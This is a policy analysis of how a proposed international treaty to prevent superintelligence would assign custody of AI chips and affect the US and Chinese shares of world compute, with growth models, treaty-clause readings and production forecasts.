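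The researchers tracked Horinger's construction building by building in satellite images. They counted a building as operating once it looked complete and streaks of color in the images showed that its cooling-tower fans were turning. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from company statements and the share of racks reported to be in use. They expect the site to reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

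In August 2024, the largest AI data center was a Google site in Nebraska with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached the same size two years later. Over those two years, the size of the largest data center doubled every seven months.

Horinger also gets less computing out of its electricity. It has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, whereas OpenAI's data centers averaged about 920 at the end of 2025. Comparisons of countries' power capacity, which are common because power is easier to observe than chips, will therefore make China look stronger than comparisons of compute do.

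None of this shows China's total compute. Horinger holds only a few percent of the probable total, and the rest could be spread across many medium-sized sites. That would make inspections under a treaty more laborious, but it would not change China's share.

### Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and the rest

If the United States has 72% of the compute by location and China has 10%, about 18% is left for every other country. That would be 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or about twice what OpenAI was using. The cluster catalogue puts the remaining share at 10% and describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal, although all three have long been strong in conventional supercomputing. It would be hard to rank these countries more precisely, because a single large data center could move any of them up several places and the catalogue misses most sites.

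Some compute is also arriving outside the United States and China with little explanation. Murphy (2026) reports in *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* that Australia imported enough high-end chips from Taiwan in early 2026 to alter its trade balance. The likely buyers include American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Rankings that put the Gulf states near the top usually count planned data centers as if they were already built. The cluster catalogue lists a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts and an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, as much compute as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Adding it to the 2025 total would make the United Arab Emirates appear to have half of the world's compute.

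But the campus is planned for 2030, and the catalogue's researchers call their estimate very rough. They started from the announced power supply and assumed that chips in 2030 will be far more efficient. That gives 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than four times the 2025 figure for OpenAI's data centers. If the campus opens late, or with a fifth of the planned power, it will have correspondingly less computing power in 2030.

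First deliveries of chips can be a small fraction of what is planned. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain announced up to 500 megawatts of data centers, which the catalogue converts to 1.5 million H100-equivalents by 2030. The first phase was to have 18,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or 3% of that total.

Other regions besides the Gulf have this problem. The catalogue also lists a 3-gigawatt project in South Korea, a 1-gigawatt project by Reliance Industries in the Indian state of Gujarat, and several French sites with hundreds of thousands of chips each. Together these would hold more compute than all countries other than the United States and China had at the end of 2025. Some may well open on time. The Federal Reserve economists sensibly chart planned clusters separately from existing ones. They leave China out of the chart of plans because too little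 is known about Chinese projects, so even a careful ranking of future capacity would probably understate China's position.

### Which country would a data center count for?

An American company might own a data center in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. A treaty could assign those chips to Malaysia by location, to the United States by owner, or to China by user. The same question would arise on a much larger scale at the Abu Dhabi campus, because the Emirati company G42 is to build it and operate it with several American companies, and OpenAI plans to use part of it.

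| Counted by | United States | China | Main gap in the data | The Malaysian data center counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% of compute acquired since 2022 | About 10% | Chips with false or missing customs records | Malaysia |
| Owner | 71% for the five largest companies, perhaps 80% in all (end of 2025) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips | United States |
| User | No national figure; five developers use somewhere between a third and a half | No figure | Chips rented abroad | China |

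Counting chips by owner rather than by location changes the American share modestly and other countries' shares greatly. If American companies own about 80% of the world's compute and only 72% is on American soil, then at least 8% must be American-owned chips in other countries. That could be close to half of the 18% hosted outside the United States and China. The two figures come from different methods and dates, and an error of a few points in either would change the result a lot. Still, under an ownership rule, much of the compute in countries such as Malaysia might count as American.

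Although the usual complaint is about American dominance, China would have an interest in a rule that gave each country custody of the chips on its territory. China's share of the world's AI chips appears to be about twice as large by location as by legal ownership. The rule would also let China keep custody of smuggled chips without showing who bought them, if it were willing to declare them.

If national custody means physical control, location is the natural basis for it, because the host country can always seize the machines. But the host may still depend on the American owner for staff, software and spare parts. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the activities that a country's companies carry out anywhere in the world from those that take place on its territory, and warn that neither alone establishes government control. In their examples, Swiss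 companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

The rescinded US diffusion framework used both nationality and location to count chips. Its home-compute rule for American cloud companies, as Rhodium Group describes it, selected companies by nationality and then counted their chips by location. A treaty could also combine ownership and location, for instance by making the host country responsible for inspection while counting the chips toward the total of the owner's country.

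Counting chips by user would suit a rule about what chips may do, but it would be a poor basis for custody because a rental contract can change the count without any chips moving. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies are American, so no country's share changed. If the tenant had been French, a user-based count would have assigned France more additional compute than several European countries are likely to possess. That compute could have been counted as American again as soon as the contract ended.

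## Which treaty rules would hold each country's share in place?

Negotiators could assign the data center in Malaysia to any of three countries, but the assignment would cover only the chips already there. Each country's later share depends on how many chips it loses and gains. If a country has a tenth of the world's compute and receives a fifth of the net additions each year, its share will rise, even if all its old chips stay where they are. A country's share stays the same only if its share of net additions equals its share of existing compute.

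Custody of existing chips does very little by itself to hold each country's share in place. Article V of the MIRI draft, which creates the declared facilities, sets no limit on how many chips a state may have, so a state that registers its clusters and admits inspectors may keep adding more.

The clauses that could freeze each country's share of compute are mostly in Article VI, which covers new chips and the machines that make them, and Article VIII, which covers research. Article V is meant to stop anyone from hiding enough chips for a secret project, and it would work equally well whether China had a tenth of the world's compute or half. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever fraction of the total they make up, so tracking down existing chips would be worthwhile even if new ones soon far outnumbered them.

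### Moving and selling chips

A party that wants to move AI chips must give the inspectorate at least 14 days' notice, even if the chips are moving between its own data centers. The move needs the inspectorate's advance approval, and the inspectorate may send people to watch. For international shipments, the sending and receiving countries also coordinate with the inspectorate on the route, custody and receipt. On its own, this part of Article V could freeze all chips in place, because the inspectorate could refuse every transfer.

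Article VI would allow countries' shares to change, because it presumes approval for sales of AI chips within or between parties. It does so partly because chips wear out in a few years, so a sale has only a short-lived effect. As a party, China could in principle buy the Nvidia chips that American export controls now block it from buying, and its share could rise quickly.

However, Article III appears to let the United States and China each veto the inspectorate's approval of a sale. Read literally, the draft would let Washington block a Korean company's sale to a Chinese buyer. Beijing could also block American purchases, a serious threat because so many of those chips come from Taiwan. Fear of retaliation might keep each side from interfering with the other's supply. But a presumption that either rival can override offers little protection, so negotiators who wanted it to hold would have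 to exempt chip sales from the veto.

Article VI forbids unauthorized sales, but it does not oblige anyone to make authorized ones. Even without a veto, Nvidia could refuse a Chinese order, and the US government could keep its own export controls. Nvidia could sell its whole output to American cloud companies that pay more without anyone breaking the agreement.

An American rule of January 2026 shows how a government can limit new supply without affecting chips already in use. It capped shipments of each chip model to China at half the number bought for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, so China could buy at most 850,000. American buyers had largely moved on to newer models, so their total H200 purchases, and therefore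 China's allowance, had almost stopped growing.

China did not necessarily want all the chips it was offered. According to Fudan University, each approved customer could reportedly buy up to 75,000 H200s, but the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's approval. A treaty body's approval of such sales would not increase China's usable compute unless Beijing also approved them.

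Countries outside the agreement face a presumption of denial for chips and chipmaking equipment. Their share by location would shrink as their chips wore out, unless they could make their own or smuggle them in. Scher and colleagues intend access to chips to be a reason to join. Their draft does not stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries, although they mention that a stricter version could. So an outsider's share by user might last much longer than its share by location. In a separate post about holdouts, MIRI argues that the agreement can work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access, which would leave outsiders with hardly anyone to buy from.

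### Chipmaking equipment

The rule on equipment comes closest to fixing each country's share permanently. It covers the machines that print, etch, test and package AI chips. Every sale or transfer of these machines needs the consensus of the Executive Council, with no presumption of approval, so either the United States or China can block it.

Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment because a chip factory can add to a country's compute for many years. They worry particularly about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leaves. The Council must therefore assess the risk that the receiving country will divert the equipment or withdraw. The grounds for approval do not include a country's present lack of compute.

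The rule applies "within or between" parties, so it covers domestic sales. A Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply a Chinese chip factory, and an American toolmaker would need Chinese consent to supply a factory in Arizona. The draft makes no exception for replacing worn-out machines, so a long deadlock could reduce output in both countries as well as prevent expansion.

The two countries would have equal vetoes but start from very different positions. American companies get their chips from the world's leading factories, most of them in Taiwan. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that China was trying to develop everything from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. That effort needs a steady supply of new machines, foreign or Chinese, and the United States could stop it by withholding consent. China could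 retaliate against American factories, but it would be trying to hold back a leader while its own industry was still catching up.

Taiwan makes this harder. If it had no formal place in the agreement, its factories would fall under the presumption of denial and might be unable to get new equipment. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that approach. Without a similar arrangement, the rule would cut off the main source of new chips for nearly everyone.

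A treaty against superintelligence doesn't have to give two countries a veto over the world's chip industry. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a Council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members from different regions. Most decisions needed only a majority, so eight countries could have outvoted the United States and China. MIRI describes the later draft's Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two countries. For a country such as India or Brazil, that change probably matters more than anything in the custody rules.

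### Limits on production

Article VI also lets the Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit should leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion" in approved applications, while preventing stockpiles. Stockpiles would shorten breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons the agreement would need to build a prohibited AI system.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem as a game between a leader and a follower that agree to pause. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the numbers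 chosen for the example and aren't forecasts, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The production limit therefore has one of the better safety arguments in the draft, though critics of the American lead might want to delete it.

The Council may limit chip production, but only by consensus, so China could block any limit that would hold it at a tenth of the world's compute. Inspectors could still stop a particular factory, because the draft halts AI chip production wherever monitoring isn't feasible or in place, including where a government keeps inspectors out.

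Even if the two countries agreed on a limit, they would still have to decide who gets the chips, and the draft contains no rule for this. Dividing them in proportion to existing holdings would keep each country's share the same, while selling them to the highest bidders would favor the large American companies that already own most of the world's compute. Dividing them by population would shift shares toward India and Africa quite fast. If most new chips replaced old ones in the same places, countries would have only the "modest expansion" to argue over, and that might be too small to change much.

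Scher and colleagues also discuss harsher options, including a ban on all new AI chips and the destruction of existing ones. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the supply chain were gone, but they prefer to keep the benefits of permitted uses. A ban on new chips alone would still let shares shift slightly. The United States has a larger share of recent deliveries than of the whole stock, so its chips are probably younger than average. If chips everywhere last about equally long, the American share would rise slowly as older chips elsewhere failed first.

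### What counts as replacing a chip?

A like-for-like replacement rule would let a state replace its worn-out chips but not add capacity. The state could exchange each of the draft's destruction certificates for the right to install a replacement. But should a certificate allow one new chip, or as much computing power as the old chip had?

The estimates in the previous section give China about 18% of the world's AI chips and 10% of the compute. If every country replaced each of its chips with one of the same new model, China's share of compute would rise to 18%, because its average chip would then be as powerful as everyone else's. If the rule instead allotted new computing power in proportion to the capacity being replaced, China's share would stay at 10%, and it would receive about half the world average in new computing power per old chip.

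Counting chips could also widen the gap between countries. If American companies replaced their chips with models four times as powerful, while China could get only models twice as powerful, the American advantage over China would double from about 7 to 1 to about 14 to 1, even though neither country had added a chip. China should therefore want replacement by chip if it can buy the best models and replacement by capacity if it can't. It would be foolish to agree on the unit before knowing which chip sales will be allowed.

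Measuring computing capacity is better for safety than counting chips. A rule that counted chips would let the world's total compute grow with every generation of hardware, which a production limit is supposed to prevent.

But the treaty's measure of capacity could itself change countries' shares. Article II defines an H100-equivalent using a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers gets the same score in both modes. A chip with no 8-bit mode would therefore count for about twice as much under the treaty as it does in Epoch AI's estimates. A country with many such chips would see its share rise on paper as soon as it signed.

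The score also leaves out memory, which Scher and colleagues recognize as important but less so than operations per second. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100 but considerably more memory, so a state could replace H100s with H200s and run large models faster without changing its registered capacity. The inspectorate can propose changes to technical definitions, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes, so countries could dispute how capacity is measured for as long as the agreement lasts.

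### Research on better chips

Article VIII restricts the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips, as well as advances in manufacturing them. A division of the inspectorate, in which every party has a representative, decides which kinds of research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Parties may not help one another with banned research by funding it, teaching it or supplying tools. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a data center easier to hide, and because new manufacturing methods could produce chips that nobody tracks.

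If the restrictions stopped Nvidia and Huawei where they are, they would also preserve the gap between the two companies' chips. It's hard to say how large that gap is now. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, put China's best chip four years behind, but it dates from soon after Washington dropped the diffusion rule in 2025.

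The draft doesn't say whether "more powerful" is measured against a company's own best chip or the world's best. If the rule bars Huawei from improving on its own best chip, its gap with Nvidia becomes permanent. If the rule only bars Huawei from surpassing the world's best chip, Huawei can keep improving until it matches Nvidia, which would have had to stop, and the rule would help China catch up. The worry about hidden data centers doesn't obviously require the stricter reading, since a Chinese chip as good as today's Nvidia chips would be no easier to hide than those. The worry about untracked manufacturing does give some reason for it. Even under the looser reading, China would need factories to mass-produce a better design, and the United States could refuse to approve their equipment.

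The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by contrast, would make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. That wouldn't give any of them more chips, so the treaty would still protect the leaders' advantage in chips, but not their advantage in knowledge.

### Changing the rules, or leaving

A country that disliked its share could propose an amendment under Article XIV, but the Council could ignore it. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees unanimously, and countries outside it have no vote. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text. Any rule that froze shares would therefore last until both the United States and China wanted to change it.

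Shares could also change as a punishment, since under Article XI the Council may require a country that breaks the agreement to give up AI hardware. The United States and China can also veto these decisions, so only other countries could be forced to give up chips. Together, those countries have less than a fifth of the world's compute.

Article XV allows a state to withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it must either send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a Council-approved custodian abroad or permanently disable them. It then becomes a non-party, with a presumption against further sales to it. A country therefore could not join, buy chips under the presumption of approval, and then leave to build freely. On paper, a country that left would give up its share under the treaty and keep almost no computing power.

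The exit rule would be hard to enforce against a determined state and would mostly bind countries too weak to defy it. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as mutual kill switches or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses, but leave them out of the draft. It is especially hard to imagine the United States shipping three-quarters of the world's compute abroad after deciding to withdraw.

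### Three ways to combine custody with growth

Treaties with the same declared facilities and inspectors could have quite different rules for new chips. Under open growth, a state may add any chips it can make or buy, as long as it declares them. The MIRI draft starts out close to open growth for chips, but not for the equipment that makes them. If the Council limits production and allows no expansion, states could only replace their existing chips like for like.

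Fixed national ceilings would need a new clause setting a maximum capacity for each country. They differ from the "compute cap" in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which is a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. That ban applies equally to every country and does not limit the number of chips. National ceilings could be very unequal, or more equal than today's holdings, but a country below its ceiling would still need somebody willing to sell it chips.

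| Regime | Rule for new chips | What happens to shares |
|---|---|---|
| Custody with open growth | A state may add any chips it declares | They follow purchases and domestic production, and may become more or less equal |
| Custody with like-for-like replacement | A state may only replace worn-out chips | They stay the same if the rule counts capacity; if it counts chips, they move toward countries whose replacements bring the largest improvement |
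| Custody with fixed national ceilings | A state may add chips up to its own maximum | They freeze if ceilings equal present holdings; otherwise they can move toward the ratio of the ceilings, if countries below their maximum can get chips |

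## How would shares change with and without a limit on new chips?

A treaty that covers only who keeps today's chips will matter less each year, because new chips will soon outnumber them. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the installed stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up 40% of the world's compute after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

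### If the total keeps growing

Suppose a country has a share s of today's compute and receives a share f of everything that companies install from now on. After n years, today's chips make up 0.4^n of the total and newer chips make up the rest. The country's share is then:

s × 0.4^n + f × (1 − 0.4^n) = f + (s − f) × 0.4^n

The gap between the country's share and f therefore shrinks by 60% each year, so the starting share hardly matters after a few years.

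China hosts about 10% of the world's compute. If it gets 5% of new supply, its share falls to 7% after one year, 5.8% after two and 5.3% after three. If it gets 20%, its share rises to 16%, then 18.4%, then 19.4%. The American share would change less, because the United States has 72% now and received 78% of deliveries in the first half of 2026. If it kept receiving 78%, it would have 77.6% after three years.

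A country can gain compute even as its share falls. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises almost sixteenfold in three years, so even if China's share fell to 5.3%, it would have about eight times as much compute as it has now.

Most of this model's simplifications have little effect on its results. Epoch AI's growth figure of 2.5 is for new capacity, and the installed stock grows at the same rate only if new capacity has been growing steadily for several years. In practice the two rates are close, since the stock grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year. The model also ignores chips that fail. If a fifth of today's chips failed each year while the total still grew 2.5-fold, today's chips would make up 3.3% of the total after three years instead of 6.4%, and shares would approach f slightly faster.

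The exact growth rate matters little as long as it is high. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, China would hold 5.5% of it after three years if it got 5% of new supply, and 18.9% if it got 20%.

A sharp slowdown in growth would make more difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet machines. At 1.25-fold growth, today's chips would still be half of the total after three years, and China's share would be 7.6% or 14.9%.

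The weakest assumption is that f, China's share of new supply, stays constant. That share depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing and on how fast Chinese factories improve, and it could change a lot within a year.

### If a treaty caps the total

If a treaty caps total computing power and each country replaces its worn-out chips with equal capacity, shares never change. A treaty could instead cap the total but let replacements go to different countries from the chips they replace. If chips last five years and equal amounts of compute wear out each year, a fifth of the total is replaced annually. Each year, a country's share would then move by a fifth of the gap between its original share and its share of the replacements. If China started with 10% of the total and received 20% of the replacements, its share would be 12% after one year, 16% after three and 20% after five.

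In reality, shares would move much more slowly at first, because today's chips are young. After several years of 2.5-fold annual growth, about 61% of the world's compute is less than a year old and under 2% is more than four years old. If every chip lasts exactly five years, less than 2% of the total would need replacing in the first year of a cap, about 15% over the first three years, and about 61% in the fifth year.

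So even a treaty designed to redistribute compute through replacements would barely change shares for three years. China's share would still be 11.5% after the third year and about 14% after the fourth, and then jump to 20%. A country that wanted a larger share would have to trust the others to keep their promise when the large batch of replacements came due. Negotiators could avoid this wait by retiring some chips early or by letting countries with small shares add chips from the start.

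The table shows China's share after three years if it starts from 10%.

| Assumption about the total | China gets 5% of new chips | China gets 20% of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 5.3% | 19.4% |
| Grows 1.25-fold a year | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Capped, with equal amounts wearing out each year | 7% | 16% |
| Capped, with chips as young as they are now | 9.2% | 11.5% |

### How many new chips can China make?

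The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 2.5-fold growth would add 30 million in 2026. China would need 3 million of these to keep its 10% share.

China's own factories will supply far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese designers together might produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 4% of the world's new supply.

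Much of this year's output also depends on foreign parts that China may not be able to get again. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. About 430,000 will use memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind that is easier to get but suits only some stages of inference.

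Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone. Huawei's 2026 output is almost 4% of Nvidia's, but that figure also includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and the slower substitute, so comparing the two doesn't establish that Chinese industry is falling further behind.

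If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in both years, it gains ground on Nvidia between 2026 and 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output would be about 100 times Huawei's. The gap would narrow because Chinese memory makers would be catching up quickly, even though Huawei's chip designs would fall further behind.

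*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached similar results. He deliberately assumed very high Chinese production, rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, but his assumptions favored Huawei, so his result is hard to dismiss as exaggeration. Its weak point is the forecast for Nvidia, because the percentage falls that far only if Nvidia keeps improving its chips and increasing production.

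Comparisons of individual chips have been more favorable to China. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. In its newer report, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 almost seven times ahead of Huawei's current chip and expects the gap to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The first comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic and the second uses 4-bit. Nvidia has concentrated on low-precision arithmetic in its recent designs, so some of the apparent reversal comes from the change of measure.

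The choice of measure would also matter in a treaty. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made memory, measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance, will rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can run, so China's share of inference capacity could rise while its share of H100-equivalents fell.

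### How many can it buy?

American export rules have changed several times within a year, and China's share of new supply could change with them. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

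Under the January rule, officials review applications to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, subject to the cap of half of American shipments. A chip must score below 21,000 on an index of processing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's B300 scores more than twice the limit. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. BIS states that the conditions are meant to keep the buyer's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

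Even those sales have now stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

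Chinese companies also have less room to buy or rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) told exporters in guidance dated May 31 that they need a license to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. The November rule on remote use covers data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

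Johnson reports that the same rule requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary considers them more likely than most countries to let chips pass to others. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, and shipments already under way on November 19 have until December 21 to finish.

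These restrictions would affect the three ways of counting compute differently. If Chinese companies lose access to chips in Malaysia, that would lower China's share by user but not its share by location. Malaysia's share by location could fall if its data centers struggle to get licenses. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates count only chips that physically entered China, so they exclude chips rented abroad.

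China's share of the world's new compute in 2026, f, is probably between 4% and 8%, below its 10% share of existing compute. Chinese production would supply just under 4%. Smuggling would add another 2 points if it brought in as much in 2026 as in all earlier years together, about 660,000 H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong would add 2 more if all of them had arrived this year.

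A change of policy could easily double that figure. McGuire found that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. Together with Chinese production, those chips would amount to about 14% of the world's new supply. McGuire also notes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies regained a similar position, the case in which China gets 20% of new chips would be realistic, and its share of the world's compute would almost double in three years.

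That would require China's consent as well as the United States'. China might accept a smaller share for a few years in exchange for an industry that no foreign government could cut off.

### Forecasts to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of the world's AI data center capacity will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. The American share would be slightly below 70%. Europe's share would rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5%. All other countries together would have about 11%.

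This does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, because the two measure different things. Europe 2031 counts gigawatts of electric power, and Chinese chips do less computing per gigawatt. It puts China's current share by ownership at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If that ratio stayed the same, 15% of the world's power capacity in 2031 would be only 6.5% of its compute. The ratio could get worse for China if the gap in chip performance widens as Epoch AI expects.

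The forecast also extends three years beyond Epoch AI's main projections, and a lot could change in that time. It relies partly on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project and on announced data centers, some of which may never be built. It is better evidence that China will have plenty of powered buildings than that it will have the chips to fill them.

Europe 2031 points out that chip factories are already running close to capacity, so a new data center in Europe probably takes chips that would have gone elsewhere rather than adding to the world's total compute. In an alternative scenario, Europe triples its share to 15% by 2031, mostly at the expense of the United States, which loses about 9 percentage points. China loses only about 1.5 because it is cutting its dependence on Western chips. A treaty that capped production would tighten this competition, but countries are already competing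 for a limited supply without one.

### What could bring China closer?

The strongest case that China could catch up rests on growth in its memory production after 2028. Analysts expect CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to triple its wafer capacity by 2030 and devote a much larger share of it to high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's capacity for such memory rises 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12–18 times Huawei's forecast output for 2028 and 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output for that year.

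China could raise its share through its own production, but only if growth elsewhere stalled between 2028 and 2030. Chinese factories would supply about 10–15% of the world's new compute in 2030 if production outside China stopped growing after 2028, and about 5–8% if it doubled. These estimates assume that Huawei still makes 80% of China's domestic AI compute and Nvidia still makes about three-quarters of the world's.

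Lithography is likely to take longer. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030, which leaves its factories with older equipment until then. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, and American export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. But its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack more advanced circuits in 2028. Large, hot AI chips are also much harder to stack than the phone chips Huawei is practicing on.

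Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy conclude that China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. They report that it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, up from a third as much in 2000. The Chinese government can also speed up permits and override local opposition. This advantage cannot raise China's share of computing power while chips remain the scarcer input.

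The United States has the opposite problem. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes up to five. In northern Virginia, a new data center may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Political opposition is also growing. Many companies avoid the queue by generating power on site with gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

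When the total grows this fast, countries that open data centers late lose share, so much of the American lead depends on opening them quickly. If every American data center ran a year behind its current schedule and all others opened on time, the United States would have 51% of the world's running compute instead of 72%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, because owners would send chips to places that could power them.

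Most of the compute lost to American delays would probably not go to China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modeled the value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and ranked the United States second, after the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay, the United States fell to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. China was not among the ten, and American companies cannot freely send their best chips there. They would be more likely to build in Finland or Abu Dhabi, which would reduce the share of compute located in the United States but not the share American companies own.

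### Whom would a freeze help?

A freeze should be compared with what would happen without an agreement. It helps China if the American lead would otherwise widen, and the United States if China would otherwise catch up. Critics of national custody tend to compare a freeze instead with equality, or with an imagined future in which other countries catch up.

| Outcome after three years | China | United States | American compute per unit of Chinese |
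|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's shares | 10% | 72% | 7 |
| No agreement; China gets 5% of new chips and the United States 78% | 5.3% | 77.6% | 15 |
| No agreement; China gets 20% of new chips and the United States 68% | 19.4% | 68.3% | 3.5 |

On present evidence, the second row is the better guide to the next few years. China is probably getting less than a tenth of new supply, Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales, and the stockpile of foreign memory is running out. If a freeze were signed today, China's share in three years would be roughly double what it would be without one. American officials who want to preserve the lead in chips would therefore have good reason to oppose a freeze.

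The timing of the agreement would matter almost as much as its terms. If China continued to receive 5% of new chips during two years of negotiations, a freeze would fix its share at 5.8% instead of 10%. The United States could improve its position by negotiating slowly, unless the treaty used shares from an earlier date.

China could also maintain its share much more easily under a freeze than under open growth. If it had about 2 million H100-equivalents and chips lasted five years, it would need an average of 400,000 a year to replace its stock. Its own factories might make that many before 2028, even without foreign memory. To hold 10% of a total growing about 2.1-fold a year, it would need about 13 million in 2028 alone. However, the number of replacements needed would vary from year to year, and China would depend on the treaty allowing its factories to keep running and repair their equipment.

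The answer could change over a long agreement. If Chinese memory production began growing rapidly around 2030 while power shortages slowed American construction, a freeze that had protected China in the 2020s would start to hold it back. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until about 2040, well beyond any of these production forecasts, so the critics could be right about the later years even if they are wrong about the first few.

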